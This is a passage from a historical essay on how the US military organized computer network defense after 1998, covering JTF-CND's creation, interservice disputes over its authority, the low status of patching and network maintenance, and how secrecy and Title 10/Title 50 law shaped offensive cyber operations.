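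The remaining disagreement was over where to put the task force. One proposal was San Antonio, where the military already had a joint center for command and control warfare and the Air Force had its Information Warfare Center. The operations deputies endorsed San Antonio in May. DISA's director, Lieutenant General David Kelley, then offered space in his agency's operations center in the Washington area, which already monitored the department's networks around the clock. The Joint Chiefs ordered the task force's creation on 23 July, and on 11 August the Pentagon announced that it would be in Washington.

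The task force was housed at DISA largely for the agency's technical resources. According to the official history of its successor, JTF-GNO (Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations), being in Washington also put it close to senior leaders, the NSA and the FBI's infrastructure protection center. The services had refused to take orders from DISA, but they could accept a task force that used its building and equipment. Campbell became both the task force's commander and DISA's deputy director, so he could call on DISA's technicians while giving orders as a military commander.

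Robert Gourley, the naval intelligence officer who had ruled out fighting in cyberspace, became the task force's first intelligence chief. He later recalled on CTOvision that the Air Force wanted the task force to report to it so that the Air Force could lead all the military's work on networks. The other services didn't want the task force for themselves, but they all refused to let the Air Force direct their networks.

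### The Navy's objections

The most detailed record of the bargaining is *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)* (Healey, 1998), by Captain Jay Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer who helped coordinate his service's position. According to the paper, the Navy withheld its agreement to the task force's charter in October because Air Force officers were in line for both top jobs. Campbell would command, and Colonel Walter Rhoads, who had led the Air Force's information warfare squadron, was the nominee for deputy. The Navy wanted the charter to require the commander and deputy to come from different services, and it had its own candidate for deputy.

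The Navy also objected to the task force's powers, which depended on a new alert system called INFOCON (information operations condition), similar to the DEFCON levels for military readiness. Its five levels were normal, alpha, bravo, charlie and delta. Under the draft plan, once the level reached bravo, the task force would automatically gain authority to direct the units that each service had assigned to network defense.

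That threshold was fairly low. According to Healey's slide presentation from the same month, *CND-JTF Update*, bravo covered heavy probing of networks, the targeting of a particular defense organization, and attacks that had no effect on operations. A commander in Washington could therefore have gained power over Navy units because of an intrusion that had not affected any ship. But with a higher threshold, the best opportunity to contain an attack might have passed by the time it disrupted operations. The Navy resisted giving the task force any power to direct Navy units.

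The combatant commanders were also protective and saw outside direction of their network defenses as meddling in their regions. The draft gave the task force only the power to coordinate with them, so it could ask for action and share information but not give orders. Healey noted a loophole in the charter that might allow direct orders to a combatant commander, but he expected the task force to use it rarely, if ever.

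The Air Force wanted the task force's staff to include a full-time military lawyer, who could advise on the rules for using force, and full-time law enforcement and counterintelligence specialists. The Joint Staff initially refused because it wanted to keep the task force small. But a Marine general who observed Eligible Receiver had reported how hard it was to tell a crime from an attack, and therefore to decide whether the police or the military should respond, which gave the Air Force a good argument. By the following March, the Air Force had won both points.

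The planned staff was only 19 people, with ten operations officers, five people in intelligence and four in communications. Including the two top posts, the Air Force and Army each supplied six, the Navy five and the Marine Corps two. Campbell wanted officers from combat fields because he thought other commanders would take them seriously, and he planned to train them in the technology afterward. The task force relied on DISA for much of its technical expertise.

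Secretary of Defense William Cohen approved the charter on 4 December 1998, and the task force, JTF-CND, began work on 30 December. By then its staff had grown slightly, to about 25 positions. According to Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999), the first year's budget was $5.2 million, of which DISA paid $1.5 million and each service about $1.2 million. Campbell would report to Cohen through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

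### What the task force could order

JTF-CND answered Hamre's question for one kind of event. In *Talking Paper on Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense*, Healey (1999) wrote that it was mainly responsible for "strategic" attacks, which crossed the boundaries between services, commands or agencies, or had widespread or critical effects. The Air Force generally remained responsible for intrusions that affected only its own computers. Healey expected the task force's relations with the services to be "rough and acrimonious at first." He wrote that it would need extra people from DISA, the National Guard and the reserves to deal with a large attack.

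The alert system further limited JTF-CND's authority. General Joseph Ralston, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, established the system in March 1999 with the memorandum *Information Operations Condition* (Ralston, 1999). In it he made the point about shared risk that later appeared in the Joint Chiefs' 2006 cyberspace strategy, but he left most decisions with individual commanders. JTF-CND could recommend a new alert level for the whole department, but the Secretary of Defense would declare it unless he delegated that power. Commanders had to match the declared level, but the protective measures that went with it, such as disconnecting nonessential networks, were normally recommendations unless the Secretary ordered them.

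There was good reason for this caution. Ralston warned that overly aggressive countermeasures could damage the military's own communications, and a small staff in Washington could not know what every network was doing for every operation. But under this arrangement, JTF-CND might have to go back to the Secretary during a serious attack for authority to make a reluctant commander act.

The first public test came in the spring of 1999, when the Melissa virus spread by email and threatened to overwhelm some military systems. According to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999), the Defense Department's computer emergency response team had a software fix ready within 12 hours. The virus had struck on a Friday, so the defenders had a weekend to deal with it. Colonel Larry Frank, JTF-CND's chief of operations, said the military had been lucky. He described the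 task force's contribution as "command authority." Melissa was a poor test of that authority, because nobody had aimed it at the military and no commander had a reason to refuse the fix.

JTF-CND made a clearer difference to everyday communication. Bryan had become head of communications at Pacific Command, one of the headquarters the red team had broken into. He found that he could not see the state of his own networks and that the command's operations staff were not interested in it. He set up a center to monitor the networks and connected it to DISA's regional office. Within a few months, he recalled, JTF-CND had issued common definitions, so that a report of an attempt to take full control of a machine meant the same thing in Hawaii and Washington. Without shared terms, nobody could have combined reports from different services to identify a single attack.

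### What it left alone

In 1998 investigators also noticed a much longer campaign, which they called Moonlight Maze. Intruders had been copying large amounts of unclassified but sensitive material from computers at the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department and several universities, possibly since 1996. US investigators traced the campaign to Russia, which did not acknowledge it. Unlike the red team, these intruders had no reason to disrupt anything, because they wanted to keep their access.

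JTF-CND's powers were a poor fit for this kind of intrusion because they increased with the danger to military operations. Ralston suggested that an intruder who got into a system but did no damage might justify only alpha, or no alert at all, in peacetime, but charlie during a crisis. Under that approach, a spy who broke nothing could collect files for years without triggering the conditions under which JTF-CND could give orders. The task force could still investigate and share warnings, but its power to direct others was designed for an attack like the one in Eligible Receiver.

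The 1998 plan also barred JTF-CND from starting offensive action, a job it gained a year or two later.

Preventive work was a more serious gap. DISA and the Joint Staff's communications directorate wanted JTF-CND to run red teams, look for vulnerabilities and check the security of networks before an attack, but the services strongly resisted. Healey agreed that these jobs were critical but wrote that they were not part of the task force's "computer network warfighting role." The services were more willing to take the task force's orders in an emergency than to let it routinely inspect their networks.

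Yet the red team and the teenagers had mostly exploited careless handling of passwords and flaws that administrators already had the means to fix. In 1999 Air Force investigators examined the previous year's intrusions in which an outsider had gained full control of a machine. In most cases, someone had failed to follow security policy or an official warning. The investigators judged only 13 percent of the intrusions definitely unpreventable. DISA set up a system of alerts that administrators had to acknowledge, reporting whether they had made the repair. The services' communications staffs remained responsible for the repairs.

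## Why was defending networks treated as technical support?

The communications staffs who had to make those repairs configured the military's networks, managed its passwords and installed its software fixes, but most had little or no training in security. Their services had also spent much of the 1990s breaking up or demoting the organizations they worked for, and a career in communications rarely led to senior command. The specialists who hunted for intruders had less to do with running networks, yet combat officers accepted them as fighters much sooner.

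In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, Rebecca Slayton (2021), a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, distinguishes between threat-oriented and vulnerability-oriented security work. Threat-oriented work targets adversaries, and includes attacking their computers and detecting and responding to their intrusions. Vulnerability-oriented work addresses weaknesses in one's own systems through tasks such as patching (installing fixes for software flaws), setting up machines correctly and teaching users to protect their passwords. Most of the military's threat-oriented work developed in signals intelligence units, while communications and computing staff handled vulnerability-oriented work.

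Slayton treats expertise as a relationship between specialists and the people who have to trust them, and what earns that trust varies by culture. In the military, the best way for specialists to gain standing was to show that their work resembled fighting. Hunting intruders looked like combat because they are intelligent opponents who change their methods. Patching looked less like combat because it is mostly routine and nothing happens when it succeeds.

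Threat-oriented teams could also count incidents, and they used the figures to ask policymakers for more money. Administrators who patched their servers had no comparable figures, because nobody can count the intrusions that a patch prevents. Incidents rose steeply through the 1990s, but the number of computers on the internet rose just as steeply, so the figures were weaker evidence than they looked.

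### How the services organized the work

Slayton's *Making Cyber Warriors Emerge* notes that the Defense Department had about 500 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 36,000 in 1985. Units across the services set up and ran their own networks. In the early 1990s, an attempt to give DISA control over the services' purchases of information technology largely failed. Security therefore depended on whoever ran each network. A federal directive had required agencies to train these people in security since 1987, apparently with little effect.

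The Air Force seemed the service most likely to manage this well. It expected officers to gain technical depth before they took command, and it had adopted networks early. In December 1989, Air Force Communications Command had more than 54,000 people at 457 locations. In October 1990, as the Air Force cut costs after the Cold War, it moved communications personnel into the operational units they served, leaving the command with fewer than 8,000 people. In July 1991, the Air Force also stripped the command of its major command status.

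The drop from 54,000 to 8,000 was mainly a loss of control, since most of those people kept doing communications work for someone else. The arrangement suited wing commanders, who now had authority over the people running their telephones and computers. But no single organization could make all of those people follow the same security rules. Over the next several years, the Air Force also merged communications and computing specialties and encouraged officers to become generalists.

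In October 1993 the Air Force also cut costs by demoting its intelligence command in the same way, so demotion alone can't explain why the two groups fared so differently. But intelligence kept many specialists together in San Antonio, where the Information Warfare Center had opened a month earlier. Communications officers were spread across the Air Force and had no comparable center from which to argue for their work.

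The Army had never much rewarded technical depth in its officers. Its communications branch, the Signal Corps, existed to make networks available to commanders, and protecting them from an enemy came second. In late 1996 the Army placed its Information Systems Command, which had been responsible for networks worldwide, under the headquarters that managed its combat forces in the United States. The Army then seemed to change direction. The 1997 task force that had criticized promotion boards recommended a separate career field for information operations, which included two computing specialties, and officers in those specialties gained a formal path to promotion.

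The new path did little to improve their reputation. Senior officers still said people chose such specialties because they could not succeed in a combat branch. In 2006, the same year the Joint Chiefs issued their strategy for cyberspace as a warfighting domain, the Army abolished the field and moved both computing specialties into operations support.

The Navy had the least central control of the three. Around 2000, it had 28 commands separately developing, running and maintaining their own computer systems. Officers at sea often took charge of communications temporarily, without formal training. Ashore, much of the work fell to a noncombat group of officers that was 93 percent female in 1990, when the law still barred women from combat roles. The Navy was therefore giving much of the work to officers who could not gain the combat experience that promotion rewarded.

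In 2001 the Navy created a specialty for officers who ran its networks. Promotion still depended heavily on warfare qualifications, and officers in information specialties often spent their time earning those instead of improving their technical skills.

### How intruders got in

In 1999 the Air Force investigated the previous year's worst intrusions and judged only 13 percent of them definitely unpreventable. This is the best-known evidence that neglected maintenance let attackers in. But the investigation covered one service for one year and included only detected intrusions. A careful foreign spy using an unknown flaw was less likely to be detected than a teenager using a well-known one, so the finding is a better guide to the break-ins the military caught than to all those it suffered.

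Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. In reports in 1989, 1991 and 1996, Congress's auditors blamed breaches on poorly trained system administrators. After Eligible Receiver, Keith Abernethy, who had chosen the red team's targets, said the military tended to buy technology without giving people time to learn to use it. In September 2015 the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs attributed roughly 80 percent of cyber incidents to poor user practices, poor network and data management, and poorly designed networks. That category is broader than the one the Air Force investigators used, and it includes design choices that administrators may have had no say in.

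Training was only part of the problem, because administrators also had reasons not to fix known flaws. Installing a fix can take a system out of service, and users complain much sooner about an interruption than about a security risk. Slayton reports that the Army's network command, the successor to its Information Systems Command, cooperated inconsistently with the Army's emergency response team on fixing vulnerabilities, probably for this reason. The Signal Corps trained communications officers to keep service running, so an officer who put off a patch to keep a commander's email working was following his training.

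### The Information Assurance Program

In 1994 Arthur Cebrowski, the admiral who later proposed network-centric warfare, set up a division on the Joint Staff for defensive information warfare and chose a Navy captain, William Gravell, to run it. Part of Gravell's job was to persuade private companies to secure systems that the military relied on, but their lawyers and stockholders did not want to hear that the companies were engaged in warfare. An NSA colleague suggested the term "information assurance," and by 1995 the division had taken that name. The new name helped with companies, but it dropped the word "warfare," which might have given the work more standing inside the military, and some officers regarded information assurance as technology management.

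Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, established the Defense-Wide Information Assurance Program on 30 January 1998, four days before the Air Force noticed the Solar Sunrise intrusions. The program was supposed to coordinate preventive security across a department with two to three million computers and about 100,000 local networks. Its position was weak from the start, according to *Information Security* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

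Hamre's memo called for the program to be fully operating by August 1998. The department did not approve an implementation plan until February 1999, and the plan gave no date for full operation. It called for 30 to 34 staff from the services, the Joint Staff and defense agencies, but the program never filled more than 16 of those posts at once. When the auditors visited, it had 12 people, mostly on loan from the NSA and DISA. Organizations that had not sent anyone frequently said they were short of staff. Some posts were also hard to fill because people thought taking one would hurt their careers.

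The program had no budget of its own and no power to make anyone cooperate. Defense organizations were due to submit plans for training and certifying their staff by August 1998, but nobody enforced the deadline, and some still had not submitted plans when GAO reported in March 2001. The department also had no common policy on intrusion detection. Yet its chief information officer had ranked information assurance as the second most important issue in information technology, after the Year 2000 bug.

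Officials from several parts of the department told GAO that they valued the program and that existing coordination would not have happened without it. Others said each organization should manage its own security. GAO blamed the slow progress on weak management and missing staff, but it had not tried to measure whether a full staff would have reduced intrusions. Two years later, GAO testified that the department still reported needing to correct weaknesses faster and make sure people followed its security policies.

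The department created JTF-CND the same year, with a smaller planned staff, and it also relied on the services for people. But the task force had a charter signed by the secretary of defense, a commander who could direct units assigned by each service, and a first-year budget to which every service contributed. When the services had to find people and money for network security, they did more for the organization that looked like a military headquarters. Status may not fully explain the difference, because Solar Sunrise had also given senior officials a reason to act on the task force.

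### "We don't fix computers"

The services' resistance had kept preventive work out of JTF-CND's mission. In a later briefing, Healey, the Air Force captain who had recorded the bargaining, offered a rationale for the exclusion. He described computer network defense as active, directed outward at enemies, and requiring operational expertise, and information assurance as passive, directed inward, and requiring expertise in managing networks. "We don't fix computers," Colonel Larry Frank, the task force's chief of operations, said more bluntly in October 1999.

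Healey's categories overlapped in practice. The task force depended on contractors and DISA technicians, and the quickest response to many intrusions was to close the flaw the intruder had used. But the distinction helped the task force, because combat commanders would have found it easier to dismiss an organization whose officers checked passwords.

The exclusion was about both control and the low status of administrators. The services would have had reason to refuse routine inspections by an outside headquarters even if they had thought highly of their administrators. The evidence from 1998 doesn't show which motive mattered more.

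The military soon began to treat some network defense as operations. In briefings to Congress, Campbell counted red teams and DISA's vulnerability alerts as operations, but left out the training of users and administrators. In 2013, joint doctrine made running and securing the Defense Department's networks one of three types of cyberspace operation, alongside offensive and defensive operations. The headquarters responsible for this work adopted the phrase "Fight the DODIN," using the official abbreviation for the Department of Defense Information Network.

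The low status of vulnerability-oriented work therefore explains little of the delay between Eligible Receiver and the Gates memo. JTF-CND got its operational standing early, by leaving that work to others. The status gap had more influence on who led the organizations that followed. When Gates told the services to set up headquarters to support Cyber Command, the Army's intelligence command and its network command both lobbied for the mission, which promised more money and a third star for the commander. Army leaders thought the network command was not focused enough on threats, and in October 2010 they put it under the operational control of a new Army Cyber Command.

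Later career reforms kept the same division. According to *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025), the reformers who created the Army's cyber branch in 2014 had to manage tensions within Army culture. The branch took over attack and active defense, while specialists in securing networks stayed in support fields. In the Navy, the officers who ran networks came to have fewer commands open to them, partly because the service had hired civilians to do the work. Officers in attack and active defense do not seem to have faced the same decline.

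### The Air Force renames a profession

The Air Force tried to raise the status of its communications officers by officially classifying their jobs as operations. On 30 April 2010, three weeks before Cyber Command began operating, it moved its entire communications and information officer field, more than 3,000 people, into a new cyberspace field.

Planners had wanted to build the new field from four specialties: communications, intelligence, electronic warfare and space. Air Combat Command refused to give up its electronic warfare officers, and the Air Force's intelligence agency did not want to lose people to a field it would not control. Communications officers were eager to join because it would raise their standing. As a result, most people in the new field were already running the networks, and the Air Force still needed them to do that.

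First Lieutenant Robert Lee, who led a cyber team in an Air Force intelligence squadron, thought the change had been a mistake. In *The Interim Years of Cyberspace* (2013), he wrote that the United States had at first seen cyber power mainly as a way to keep communications open. In *The Failing of Air Force Cyber*, published that November, he argued that communications and cyber operations were separate professions that the Air Force had merged in name only. He wrote that installing a vendor's patch "is not defense; it is maintenance."

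His main objection was practical. Every new cyberspace officer took the same six-month course, which covered military communications as well as cyber operations. By his account, only about two students in a class of 15 went on to operational cyber missions, so instructors had to keep the material simple enough for the other 13. Officers already in cyberspace-related jobs, most of which were really communications jobs, could earn the same badge through a much shorter online course. Commanders who needed an expert couldn't rely on the badge or the job title, so they asked for people they already knew.

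Lee wrote that the people who set up and maintained networks might matter more than the operators who fought intruders, if they did their work well. In a later survey of Air Force cyberspace officers, some shared his objection to calling everything operations, while others wanted to be operators. One complained that the label turned "support" and "maintenance" into "dirty words" and cost the field credibility with officers who knew what the jobs involved. Another said that every cyberspace officer should be attacking or defending, and that none should be maintaining networks.

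Defenders of the conversion answered Lee in the comments under his article. One wrote that the Air Force could either spend decades training a new profession from scratch or convert people it already had. Another reader, Brian Jenrette, said he and his colleagues had raised much the same concerns as Lee while planning the new field between 2005 and 2009, and had thought it unwise to put every communications officer into it. These are unverified recollections, but they suggest that the Air Force knew about the problem and accepted it to get a large force quickly.

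The Air Force later split the field into network operations and cyber warfare. In *Disruptive by Design*, Lee called the split mostly superficial because the two job descriptions were confusingly similar and most of the training was still shared. He compared network officers to aircraft maintenance personnel, who were not operators either but were "equally vital."

As the Air Force moved communications personnel into cyber operations, it still needed people to maintain its networks. In 2018 it turned to contractors, at a cost of $6 billion, according to *Improving the U.S. Air Force's Cyber Defense Strategy*, from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center. An Air Force planning document said the aim was to "divest" costly work that took up too many people. The conversion had raised the officers' official status, but the Air Force was now trying to hand off much of their old work.

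### Why aircraft get repaired

Lee's comparison with aircraft maintenance suggests that status alone does not explain the neglect of networks. Aircraft mechanics are also support staff, yet the Air Force still repairs its aircraft, probably because commanders count the aircraft that can fly and a broken one counts against them. According to DefenseScoop, Stanton, a military cyber leader and former infantry officer, argued that the military understands the readiness of a tank or a ship but had put off maintaining its networks for three decades because it did not think of them as weapon systems.

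The Information Assurance Program had tried to fix this. Its first goal was to include network security in the reports that tell leaders whether forces are ready to fight, and its staff drafted measures such as the number of system outages in a given period. But the department's reporting systems could not easily record the data. In 2001, GAO expected no department-wide reports before late 2002, and nobody had tested whether the measures were accurate.

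Joint doctrine classified maintenance as an operation in 2013, but that did not solve the problem either. In October 2015, the head of Cyber Command and the Defense Department's chief information officer described the department's networks as "not defendable" and issued a plan that made commanders responsible for checking that their servers had the required patches. By 2020, auditors could not determine the status of seven of the plan's 17 tasks, because nobody was responsible for making sure they got done. The department's inspector general also found that the department was not consistently fixing weaknesses its own red teams had discovered, more than twenty years after Eligible Receiver. Slayton takes no position on whether maintenance should count as warfighting, but she argues that the military still undervalues it.

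The Navy had more success by changing who controlled the networks. In October 2000 it hired a contractor to merge as many as 200 networks, many of which could not work together, into one. The Navy had badly underestimated how complicated its systems were, and its attempts to speed up the work alienated many users. But by 2006 it had replaced more than 1,000 old networks and greatly improved security. The secretary of the Navy admitted that the old technology "was insecure because we bought it and built it that way." Communications specialists also gained some standing in these years, making up most of the initial staff of a new Naval Network Warfare Command. The Navy did not create a warfare qualification and pin for its information specialists until 2010.

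## How did secrecy about offensive tools limit understanding?

Commanders were interested in what people who attacked networks could do, but only a small group had permission to hear about it. Few senior officers wanted to hear from the administrators who patched the military's networks, even though they could talk about their work with anyone.

Every military keeps some details of its weapons secret, but network attack tools are easier to defeat than most weapons once an enemy learns how they work. An enemy who learns the range of a missile still has to build something to stop it, which can take years. *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack Capabilities* (2009), edited by Owens, Dam and Lin for the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, explains why network tools are more fragile. An attacker needs a vulnerability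 (such as a software flaw), a way to reach it, and a payload (the program that runs once the attacker is inside). A target who learns about the flaw can often patch it, and one who learns about the route can disconnect a machine. Either step may make the tool useless.

### Using an access or keeping it

Spying through a network requires the same three things as attacking it, and only the payload differs. An intruder who can copy a foreign general's files can often delete them too, but deleting them would reveal the intrusion. A government with access to an enemy's network therefore has to choose between attacking, which may end its access, and continuing to collect information, possibly for years.

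The 1994 plan to tie up Haiti's telephone lines, for example, would have kept the air defenses from communicating, but any US intelligence officers listening to Haitian calls would have heard nothing.

This conflict gives spies a reason to limit what anyone says about attack, because a remark about what the military could disrupt may reveal where the government is already listening. Disrupting an adversary's networks also creates a need to establish and maintain access in advance, the legal scholar Robert Chesney writes in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*. A military that wants the option of attacking in a crisis has to break in beforehand and keep its access secret until then.

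The best-known public dispute of this kind was about a web forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to uncover plots in Saudi Arabia. Nextgov's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010), which introduced a Washington Post report on the case, said that by early 2008 top US military officials believed that extremists planning attacks on US troops in Iraq were using the site. Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board* described it as a "honey pot," or bait, that attracted many extremists and gave both governments a wealth of intelligence. The military shut it down anyway. Gizmodo named the NSA as the agency responsible, while other accounts mention only the military.

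Joseph Wippl, a CIA operations officer for 30 years, was not surprised by the US cyberattack on a CIA website. He said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the military would always expose a clandestine operation if American lives might be in danger, though he thought it could have been more tactful with the Saudis.

Observers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Jihadica's *Spy Forums*, a post on a blog about jihadist movements, called the lack of coordination between agencies appalling. But Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*, a commentary from a defense think tank, said the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the CIA and the NSA all took part in authorizing the operation. If so, the agencies knew about one another's interests but disagreed about which mattered more, and the case is stronger evidence of the conflict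 between using access to a target and preserving it than of secrecy keeping agencies from talking.

The case is better evidence of how secrecy affected outsiders. The Jihadica writer followed these forums closely but still could not tell which one the Post meant, because several had disappeared in 2008, including Ekhlaas in September and Hesbah in November. Opening remarks at a 2010 U.S. House hearing cited the Post's story as an example of extremists passing information about US operations to insurgents. Members of Congress may have had classified briefings on the case, but the remarks in open session relied on the newspaper's account.

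The same conflict arose years later when Cyber Command attacked the online operations of the Islamic State (ISIS). The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, noted that intelligence officers would welcome the damage to the group's recruiting but would wonder how much intelligence they had lost because of the attacks.

### Title 10 and Title 50

US law treated the two uses of a break-in, attack and exploitation, as separate activities. A table by Owens and colleagues shows the division as of 2009. Attack came under Title 10 and belonged to a component of Strategic Command. The Air Force was its main advocate in the government, and the people who did it counted as warfighters. Exploitation came under Title 50 and belonged to the NSA, and the people who did it counted as part of the intelligence community. In 2004 the Pentagon had put the NSA's director in charge of attack as well, which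 made one officer responsible for both uses but did not change the laws that applied to each.

The legal label also determined who in Washington would hear about an operation. Chesney (2012) explains in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* that a covert action, in which the US government intends to hide its role, needs the president's approval, and the government must report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Military operations that the government does not acknowledge can avoid both requirements. The president or the secretary of defense must authorize such an operation if it supports a war that the military is still planning, but not if the war is already under way. In both cases, the military does not have to report the operation to the intelligence committees.

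In a May 2010 talk, John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, said that the way officials described a cyber operation would decide who reviewed it and how Congress oversaw it. He envied the Pentagon's freedom. The little he understood of its operations sounded to him like covert action, but his work at the CIA had kept him too busy to look into them closely. He said officials had been discussing the question since the Clinton administration. The fullest version of his remarks is a blog transcription, emptywheel's *John Rizzo* (2010), whose writer warned that Rizzo mumbled and that it might contain errors, although Chesney's article quotes part of the same passage.

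When Cyber Command began operating, the government had not settled whether certain online attacks counted as covert action. Chesney cites a November 2010 Washington Post story in which the CIA claimed them as covert action, while the military considered them part of its fight against terrorism. The story also described a draft Justice Department opinion that avoided deciding whether network attacks outside war zones were covert, but concluded that they would need permission from any country whose servers or networks might be involved.

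Some lawyers thought people made too much of the division between Title 10 and Title 50. Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, argues that the two titles support each other and that the secretary of defense has authority under both. On his reading, an operation that the secretary has ordered and that is under military command is a military operation, not an intelligence activity. This answers the claim that the law kept soldiers and spies from working together, but not Chesney's concern about Congress, because two agencies can cooperate closely on an operation that only some committees, or none, hear about.

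### Outside the compartments

The government also restricts its most sensitive programs through compartmentation, which requires even people with top secret clearances to get separate approval to learn about a particular program. This limits the damage that one spy or careless official can do, but it also means that someone may not know enough to ask for access.

Secrecy should have made planning harder. According to Owens and colleagues, network attacks became part of military operations when planners explicitly included them in battle plans, and planners could hardly include tools they had never heard of. But the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The shortages of forces and authorities that General Kevin Chilton reported in 2010, for example, could have hampered planning even without secrecy.

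Secrecy's effect on defenders is also an inference. Militaries use much of the same commercial software, so a military that keeps quiet about a flaw in an enemy's systems may leave the same flaw open in its own. This danger was probably greatest with skilled foreign spies, who might find the flaw independently. But for most of the break-ins that the Air Force caught in 1998, defenders already had the information they needed.

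The Senate Armed Services Committee was concerned that the Pentagon had left cyber activities out of its quarterly report on clandestine activities, according to an Associated Press report cited in emptywheel's *Hiding Our Cyberwar from Congress*. Michael Vickers, the nominee for the Pentagon's top intelligence job, replied that the law did not specifically list cyber activities. In 2011 Congress considered a bill that would have authorized some military cyber operations. emptywheel's *Congress to DOD You Must Start Briefing Us on Cyberwar Now* (2011) quotes Chesney's explanation that the wording covered operations that the military meant to hide but not to deny. Such operations would probably not have counted as covert action.

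Congress was partly responsible for its lack of information. In 2003 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to extend its oversight to some clandestine military operations. According to Chesney, the armed services committees of both houses joined the Pentagon in opposing the change, and it failed. The dispute was mainly about special forces, but a rule on secret military operations in general might also have covered network attacks.

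Between Eligible Receiver and the Gates memo, strategists outside the government could study warnings, exercises and attacks on the United States, but no acknowledged US attack. The first offensive hacking operation that the Pentagon acknowledged was Glowing Symphony, part of the campaign against the Islamic State, according to Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim ‘success’ in hacking ISIS* (2020). That operation dates back at least to 2016, after the Gates memo.

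### An open study of a closed subject

The National Research Council published its study on 29 April 2009, less than two months before Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command. The committee's leaders were Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Kenneth Dam, who had held high posts in the State and Treasury departments. The committee used no classified information.

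In 2009, a National Research Council committee concluded that US policy and law on the use of cyberattack were "ill-formed, undeveloped, and highly uncertain." It found that this was partly because secrecy had impeded debate about what US cyberattack involved and what it might lead to. Because the public and Congress saw so little, officials were more likely to make policy that served narrow or short-term interests. The committee also found that secrecy had inhibited research outside the government.

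Owens complained that Americans were discussing cyberattack "only behind closed doors," according to the news release *Greater transparency needed in development of US policy on cyberattack* (2009). Dam told reporters that secrecy had held back discussion of the law, ethics and consequences of cyberattacks, according to CIO's *Panel calls for national dialog on gov't cyberattacks*. He wanted a national debate like the one about nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Earlier that month, Chilton had told reporters that the military had rules for cyber warfare but declined to describe them.

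Because the committee chose to avoid classified material, it could publish a long analysis of the law of war, deterrence and escalation, which showed how much people could discuss without revealing any tools. But its members could not check whether officials were having a better debate in private. They wrote that the United States had not publicly stated a comprehensive policy, so a classified one could have existed. They also had to guess at US capabilities, reasoning that the government could do at least as much as the most sophisticated cybercriminals and probably more.

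Owens and colleagues objected to the secrecy around policy, such as when the United States would attack and who would decide. They did not want the government to publish its tools, and they recommended that it keep developing them.

### Twenty years to open one exercise

Eligible Receiver helps test whether secrecy went further than protecting tools required, because the red team's tools were already public. The military had a good reason to classify the exercise's records in 1997, since they described weaknesses in its networks, but that reason became weaker as it replaced its computers.

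For years, the National Security Archive's Freedom of Information Act requests produced only one heavily redacted set of briefing slides. Its researchers then found eight declassified documents in the Defense Department's online reading room, released in response to someone else's request. They matched the case number to a log of requests, which they had also obtained through the act. Martelle reported in 2018 that the requester was Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the red team.

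Sare and Keith Abernethy, his targeting officer, had been campaigning for the release of the records. John Campbell, the first commander of JTF-CND, helped by obtaining a redacted copy of the after-action video. Abernethy said he and Sare wanted to use the exercise to teach a wide audience about computer vulnerability, but that "politics and agendas" had blocked most of their efforts. Sare was surprised that the government had not declassified everything after more than twenty years. Both men had a personal interest in the release, since the exercise was a high point of their careers, and Abernethy's remark does not establish who had blocked them or why.

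In the memos by the Marine general who observed the exercise, censors released his comments on how hard it is to tell a crime from an attack but removed everything he wrote about tactical and strategic focus. The final observation report did not appear until 15 February 2021, according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Vault Project Postings*. By then Cyber Command had been a full combatant command for almost three years.

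The Pentagon could act on the exercise despite the delay in releasing the records. The Joint Staff knew the results in 1997, and officials briefed the presidential commission studying the country's critical infrastructure. The secrecy probably mattered more to people who ran networks and might have learned from a detailed account of how the red team got in, although nobody seems to have measured this.

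### What the secrecy protected

Supporters of secrecy can reply that the capability was real, that disclosure could have destroyed it, and that the people who needed to know about it were told. The intelligence committees received reports on covert action, and Rizzo called their reviews rigorous. Senior officials knew about Eligible Receiver, and several departments took part in the decision about the web forum.

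This defense is stronger for the CIA than for the military, whose operations the Senate Armed Services Committee thought were missing from its reports. It is also stronger for tools than for policy. The documents on Glowing Symphony were heavily redacted, but they revealed Cyber Command's judgment that the operation had limited the Islamic State's online recruiting by using up the group's time and resources. Readers cannot verify that judgment, but they can at least learn what the command was trying to do.

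Secrecy may have helped keep attack and defense apart. The access and skill that attackers needed were mostly inside the NSA, restricted by rules written to protect intelligence sources, while the defenders at JTF-CND depended on DISA and the services' communications staffs. Combining the two jobs meant giving more people access to the NSA's secrets or giving the NSA's director more power over military networks. Secrecy does little to explain why the services resisted joint control of their networks in 1998, since they objected even though they had the results of Eligible Receiver.

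## Why did the Air Force's bid to lead in cyberspace fail?

JTF-CND had no permanent owner when it began work in 1998. Over the next decade, the Pentagon moved its mission from one headquarters to another, combined it with computer attack, and then separated the two. The Air Force, which had wanted the task force, tried between 2005 and 2008 to lead in cyberspace by building its own command.

### The mission changes hands

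In October 1999 the task force came under US Space Command, then the combatant command for military satellites. Space Command was based in Colorado, but the task force stayed with DISA in the Washington area. In mid-2000 Major General David Bryan, who had set up the network monitoring center at Pacific Command, took over the task force from Campbell.

Sources disagree about when the task force took on the attack mission, with dates from late 1999 to 2001. According to JTF-GNO's official history, the secretary of defense decided in early 2000 to combine the missions, but the new name, Joint Task Force-Computer Network Operations (JTF-CNO), took effect on 1 April 2001. A heading in the same history gives October 2000. The attack planners probably arrived before the paperwork was done.

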